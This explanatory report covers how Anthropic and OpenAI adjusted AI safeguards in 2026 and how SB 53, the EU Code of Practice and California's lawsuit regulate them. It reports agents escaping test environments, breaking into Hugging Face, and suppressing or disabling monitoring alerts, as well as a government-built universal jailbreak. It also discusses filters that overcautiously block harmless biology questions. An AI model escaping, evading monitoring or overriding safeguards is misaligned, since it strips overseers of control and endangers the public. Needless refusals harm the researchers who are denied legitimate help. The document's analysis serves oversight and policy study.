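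Fable 5 launched with very cautious safeguards. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless to be more confident of catching the harmful ones, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, the safeguards blocked almost all biology questions, and Anthropic acknowledged that they were "still stricter than would be ideal". pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers after they learned that a model promoted for drug discovery would pass questions on biological and chemical research to an older one.

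Anthropic argues that it would otherwise have had to delay the model for weeks or months to make the filter more precise. This is a good argument for programmers, who got the model sooner. For a virologist, the early release was no better or worse than a delay.

Benchmark results give some idea of how much safeguards reduce a model's performance. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1, the public version, scored 55.8% on a set of difficult coding tasks, about one-twelfth lower than the 60.9% scored by Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. The gap depends heavily on the type of task. On a set of scientific research tasks, the next version of Fable scored only 0.7 percentage points less than its Mythos counterpart.

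The table shows how the two companies have changed their limits since June 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Change | What remained restricted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | Anthropic announces a stricter cyber classifier for Fable 5 | More harmless coding requests than before |
| 7 August | Fable 5 answers far more questions about health, clinical work and basic biology | Virology, toxicology, molecular design and other professional research |
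| September | Fable 5.1 may look for software vulnerabilities | Writing exploits, penetration testing, and scanning compiled programs for flaws |
| 5 November | OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber to some Daybreak Red customers | Use by the general public |
| By November | Security teams and life scientists can apply for more capable Claude models with fewer restrictions | Use without vetting |

Anthropic loosened the biology filter through much the same process as for repairing a jailbreak. It rewrote the filter's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, made new training data, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

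Anthropic's summaries make it hard to tell how much more accurate the filters have become. In August it reported about 85% fewer biology interventions of all kinds. In September it described the same figure as a drop in wrongful interventions on elementary biology and medical questions. For cybersecurity, it reports "60% fewer false positives" in one place and about 60% fewer interventions per session in another. Some of the cybersecurity improvement comes from Anthropic now allowing Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities, which benefits users but doesn't make the filter more accurate.

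Closing the hole that Amazon found took less than three weeks. The first large corrections for excess caution came about eight weeks after launch in biology and about twelve weeks after launch in cybersecurity. Developers have good reason to fix holes first, since a missed attack can do much more harm than a wrongly blocked question, but researchers whose work the filter blocks may wait months for a correction.

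Anthropic has also changed its 30-day data retention, which business customers had objected to. Under a new system, customers will keep the records on their own cloud infrastructure, where automated checks can look for misuse. By default, the customer, not Anthropic, will do any human review. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no retention. This seems to leave a temporary gap, because Anthropic introduced retention to detect attacks spread over many requests.

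### Wider access to the cyber models

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its safeguards would create "more friction than we ultimately intend", and promised to keep adjusting the monitor that can pause or end a user's task. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often the monitor stops legitimate tasks, or whether that rate has fallen since September.

The clearer change has been in access for defenders. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* describes the model as a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research and to stay within the targets a researcher is allowed to test. OpenAI considers it better than Astra at most cyber tasks, even those that Astra does not refuse, and compensates for the greater ability with stricter conditions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* lists extra identity and account security requirements,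 and more frequent check-ins from the model to OpenAI during high-risk work.

OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes access for NATO, Ukraine's digital ministry, the European Union's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland. It also cites a European review that used several frontier models to examine 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% as genuine. This suggests that defenders lose a valuable tool when they can't use such models, though attackers would find genuine flaws just as useful.

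Some security researchers still say the restrictions on Daybreak Blue are too tight and put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download an open-weight model and remove its guardrails.

Anthropic has widened access in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can now apply for advanced cyber functions on several Claude models, whereas previously they could get Mythos models only through a small partner programme. Life scientists have their own application process. Anthropic can now give many blocked professionals access by checking who they are, without loosening the public filter.

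### ASL-3 after Opus 4

Anthropic also kept the option of removing the ASL-3 safeguards entirely. It had activated them for Claude Opus 4 only as a precaution, so it could return the model to the ordinary ASL-2 protections if it determined that the model was below the threshold. The only condition was this determination, which Anthropic would have made itself.

Anthropic does not seem to have used this option, and the reasons for using it weakened over time. By early 2026 the company had designed a filter so cheap to run that removing the protection would have saved little. Anthropic also needed the same protections for newer models.

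Anthropic soon extended ASL-3 beyond its largest models. Claude Sonnet 4 had launched under ASL-2, but its successor, Sonnet 4.5, launched under ASL-3 in September 2025. Anthropic released the smaller Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2 a month later, so it was still choosing the standard model by model.

The level has since become harder to follow. Readers can still find out which protections a model has, but a single label no longer summarizes them. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, shifting the emphasis from safety levels to roadmaps and Risk Reports. When it released Mythos 5.1 that September, the company wrote that the model's chemical and biological abilities fell short of the policy's "next risk tier", so it would keep the safeguards it had applied to Mythos 5. It assessed the model's cyber risk under a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

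Anthropic has also become more definite about the danger. In 2025 it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold. In August 2026 it wrote that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help with biology that they could not find elsewhere. Returning to weaker protections for models like Fable 5 would therefore need a different justification from the one Anthropic reserved for Opus 4.

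### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

The marginal-risk clause in OpenAI's framework allows OpenAI to weaken safeguards, even for a clearly dangerous model, in response to a rival's less protected model, released or not. The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it. OpenAI must also remain more protective than the rival and share information to support its claim that it does.

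The security researchers who object to Daybreak Blue make a similar argument when they point out that attackers can already use open-weight models.

But if the other model has no safeguards, almost any filter would satisfy the requirement to remain more protective. The main constraint would then be OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk. A second unprotected model could still add to the danger, for example by being easier to use or better at a particular kind of attack.

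OpenAI does not seem to have announced any use of the clause. In cybersecurity, it instead reports strengthening its safeguards at each launch since February 2026.

Other developers' models can also affect OpenAI's safeguards even when OpenAI does not invoke the marginal-risk clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether a model's protections are sufficient. It could therefore accept weaker protections for a new release because similar models were already available, and the framework would not require OpenAI to announce this as a marginal-risk adjustment.

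The scope of Anthropic's cyber filter also depends on competitors' models. The filter is meant to block Fable from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find. As those models improve, the restriction covers fewer vulnerabilities, even if Fable and the wording of the rule stay the same.

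## What laws and outside authorities add

When Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, no law specifically penalised a developer for breaking one. California and the European Union have since made some of the steps between threshold and safeguard legal duties. Both still let developers choose most of their own thresholds and safeguards, so the laws mainly hold developers to commitments they set themselves.

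### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A large developer of frontier models must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for those models, according to a bill summary on the site of the news organisation CalMatters. The word "implement" matters most because it makes it illegal for a developer to ignore the framework it has published.

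The framework must explain how the developer will prevent catastrophic risks. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, as Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is much higher, at thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that killed 200 people and did $2 billion of damage could be catastrophic under the law but fall below OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI says its other safety measures address many lesser harms, but its framework's thresholds aren't designed for those.

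Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that lawmakers limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. A developer may therefore not have to report an escape that it stops before harm results, although such near misses can reveal a weak safeguard.

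Lawmakers also removed a requirement to publish assessments of the risks from internal use. Developers instead give the state confidential summaries. Officials can learn something about risks before release, the stage when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the public can't check the summaries. The law protects employees who report safety violations, but lawmakers removed that protection for contractors, who do some of the developers' testing and monitoring.

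The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a limit lawmakers reduced from $10 million. By comparison, OpenAI has committed $1 billion to its programme for frontline cyber defenders. A single fine would hardly affect a decision to release a leading model, but an official finding that a company broke its own safety rules might worry its customers and investors more than the fine would.

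### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which was published in July 2025, describes how a company can meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties apply either way. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

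A company that signs must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must then decide whether the model's risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for problems such as tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability. It may develop, use or sell the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and assess the risks again, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary. SB 53 has no such rule, but it holds a developer to whatever conditions for release the developer put in its framework.

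The Code requires safeguards that are robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning. For security, a company must name the attackers it intends to withstand, including insiders. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard of 2025 excluded employees with access to the weights from the attackers it aimed to withstand, which would be hard to reconcile with this rule. The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one.

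Before selling a model, the company sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these providers. The report must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, what would undermine that justification, and how the company decided to proceed. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials don't have to rely on the company's scores alone. OpenAI's public account of Astra left out some of this information, such as what the Safety Advisory Group advised. The Code requires companies to share it with the AI Office, but not with the public.

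A company must also review its framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate or the company isn't following it. The review must cover any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them. A serious incident, such as the breach of Hugging Face, can require an early review.

As enacted in 2024, Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine these providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose these fines from 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be $600 million, which is 600 times the largest fine under SB 53.

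The table shows what each set of rules requires and what it leaves to the developer.

| Step | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | What the developer still chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Publish how it defines and assesses thresholds | Define measurable risk tiers and justify them | Where to set the threshold |
| Evaluation | Assess catastrophic risks | Use at least state-of-the-art tests | Most of the tests and pass marks |
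| Safeguards | Put in place what the framework promises | Use safeguards that are appropriate and robust under attack | Which safeguards to use and, within limits, how strong to make them |
| Release | Publish a transparency report | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable, and send a Model Report first | Whether the risks are acceptable |
| Internal use | Send the state confidential summaries of the risks | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable | How much internal use to allow |
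| Incidents | Report critical incidents to the state | Track and report serious incidents | How to detect them |

The EU also has to decide which models to cover. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who chaired the drafting wrote the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass that mark within a few years and called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. If officials have to read reports on hundreds of models, they will have less time to examine the most dangerous ones.

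### Why developers write their own rules

Both sets of rules depend heavily on standards that the developer writes itself. A law that punishes developers for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to make those promises vague. Suppose one company promises that its filter will block 95% of dangerous requests, and the filter blocks 93%. Another promises only "robust protection", and its filter blocks 70%. The first company has broken its promise. The second can argue that it hasn't, although its filter lets through more than four times as many dangerous requests.

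The EU Code reduces this problem by requiring measurable tiers, written justifications and state-of-the-art tests. Officials can compare a company's choices with its competitors' and ask it to explain a weaker standard. Under SB 53, a developer can also change its framework, and it no longer has to keep a promise it has removed. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, after the law took effect.

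There is still a good case for letting developers write the rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that governments may fix poor rules in place if they act too early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies, which have much of the technical expertise, design their own practices, while governments check what the companies claim. Detailed rules could also go out of date quickly. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired two of the three hacking tests it had used for GPT-5.3-Codex in February, and if a law had named those tests, developers might still have to run them.

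But this is a better argument for letting developers choose the tests than for letting them choose how much risk is acceptable. A legislature could decide how much risk the public should bear and let companies work out how to measure it. Ziosi and colleagues also say that California shouldn't stop at SB 53, and that it needs stronger evaluation and enough information about serious incidents.

SB 53 has inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. Those audits may cover whether a developer followed its own framework, which none of OpenAI's four outside assessors is due to examine.

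### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied.

OpenAI argues in its defence that the requirement doesn't cover a model without long-range autonomy. Its framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient to cause a High-level harm such as a cyberattack. The table lists the relevant passages and how each side could read them in its favour.

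| Passage in the framework | Reading that helps the critics | Reading that helps OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| High cyber models require safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" | The rule has no condition about autonomy | The rule addresses the risk described beside it, which involves autonomy |
| Models that could bypass OpenAI's controls are a risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | This explains one reason for the rule without limiting it | This identifies the models that the rule is for |
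| Under long-range autonomy, a "potential response" is to require a misalignment safeguards report for a model that is High in any tracked area | Every High model needs the report | The response applies only to models that have long-range autonomy |
| A company can show that the risk is low because the model can't act autonomously | OpenAI still had to make that case in a safeguards report | Without autonomy, the model doesn't pose the risk |

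The critics have the better reading of the first passage, which contains the actual requirement. The third passage supports OpenAI best, because it appears in the entry on long-range autonomy and is only a "potential" response. In the model's system card, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Encode is not neutral, since a California Legislature analysis (2025) lists it as one of the sponsors of SB 53. But his practical objection is sound, because OpenAI could have changed the framework before the release. OpenAI does not seem to have published the promised clarification.

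If the critics are right about the wording, OpenAI can hardly argue that it met the requirement. It monitored all internal use of its coding tool through standard setups, but reviewed the activity only afterwards. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that this couldn't prevent harm well enough to satisfy a safeguards report for internal deployment.

Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, it still had to know that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It had no robust test for this, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The evidence was mixed. The model completed none of Irregular's long attack scenarios, which supports OpenAI. But OpenAI wrote that the model's attacks on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government team found that it was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks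 after tens of hours. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cybersecurity differently from uncertainty about autonomy. It applied the safeguards against misuse without proof that the model was High in cybersecurity, but it did not apply the safeguards against misalignment because it assumed that the model lacked autonomy. A company that can't measure an ability has a weak basis for leaving out a safeguard on the assumption that the ability is missing, though OpenAI could say that its experts had good grounds for ruling out autonomy.

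No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the complaint. In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Fortune (2026) reported that experts questioned OpenAI's compliance with the same requirement again in July, after the Hugging Face incident.

A court would also have to decide how much freedom SB 53 gives a developer to interpret its own rules. The law's ban on misleading statements exempts those that are reasonable and made in good faith. That might protect what OpenAI said about its framework, but it doesn't clearly excuse a failure to follow the framework. If courts accepted any plausible reading that a company offered after a release, the duty to follow a framework would hardly constrain companies.

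### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The case does not depend on the wording of the Preparedness Framework. Bonta's office says OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). The office calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

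In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California alleges that the company assured the public its tests were under strict controls and constant oversight, while the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but hasn't answered detailed questions about those incidents. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested these allegations. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and heavily edited documents.

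According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If so, the monitoring OpenAI relies on during internal deployment was in place but could fail when a model acted against it.

OpenAI says the lawsuit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It says that since the incident it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and told the affected organisations, and that it will continue to work with the attorney general's office. The comparison with other developers may help OpenAI argue that it met the industry's normal standard, but it doesn't show that the standard was high enough. The later improvements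 are weak evidence about OpenAI's practices in July. OpenAI's conclusion that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident may help the state, because it suggests that adequate protection was already available.

The state relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the public. These claims could fill a gap left by SB 53. OpenAI's framework ties most safeguards to release, so the company might have followed it and still had too little protection around a research model. In the nuisance claim, a court can consider whether the testing endangered the public, regardless of what OpenAI had promised.

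Bonta wants the court to order secure testing environments and monitoring, and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000. The court could count many more violations, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than the fines.

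The deception claim may also change how developers describe their safeguards. It gives them a legal reason not to call a planned control active, but it may lead them to publish less, because a prosecutor can check each detailed claim. Reporting duties, such as those in SB 53 and the EU Code, are useful partly because they limit how much a company can withhold.

### Testing by the US government before release

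The federal government has a voluntary arrangement for testing models before release. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the testing framework by early August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

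Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive", but that doesn't show what the government tested or whether it found the safeguards sufficient. The government's standards aren't public, and neither side has to disclose the results or which companies took part. It is unclear whether a bad result would lead to more than advice. The arrangement is voluntary, but the government has other powers, and it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 the same month that Trump signed the order.

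Earlier government tests show what outsiders can learn when a developer publishes the results. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the UK's AI Security Institute spent about ten hours attacking its safeguards and developed a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden cyber requests, with up to 200 attempts at each request. OpenAI reported this in the system card and released the model anyway, because it judged that its defences were sufficient overall. Readers can assess that decision because they can see some of the evidence, but they have neither the results nor the standard for the tests under the June order.

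The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to publish the framework. The government has a reason to keep some of it secret, since developers could train their models to pass known questions and attackers could learn which weaknesses the government is interested in. But it could withhold the questions and still publish the kinds of danger it tests for, the results that would concern it and what happens after a model fails. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some of their cut-offs without publishing all their test questions.
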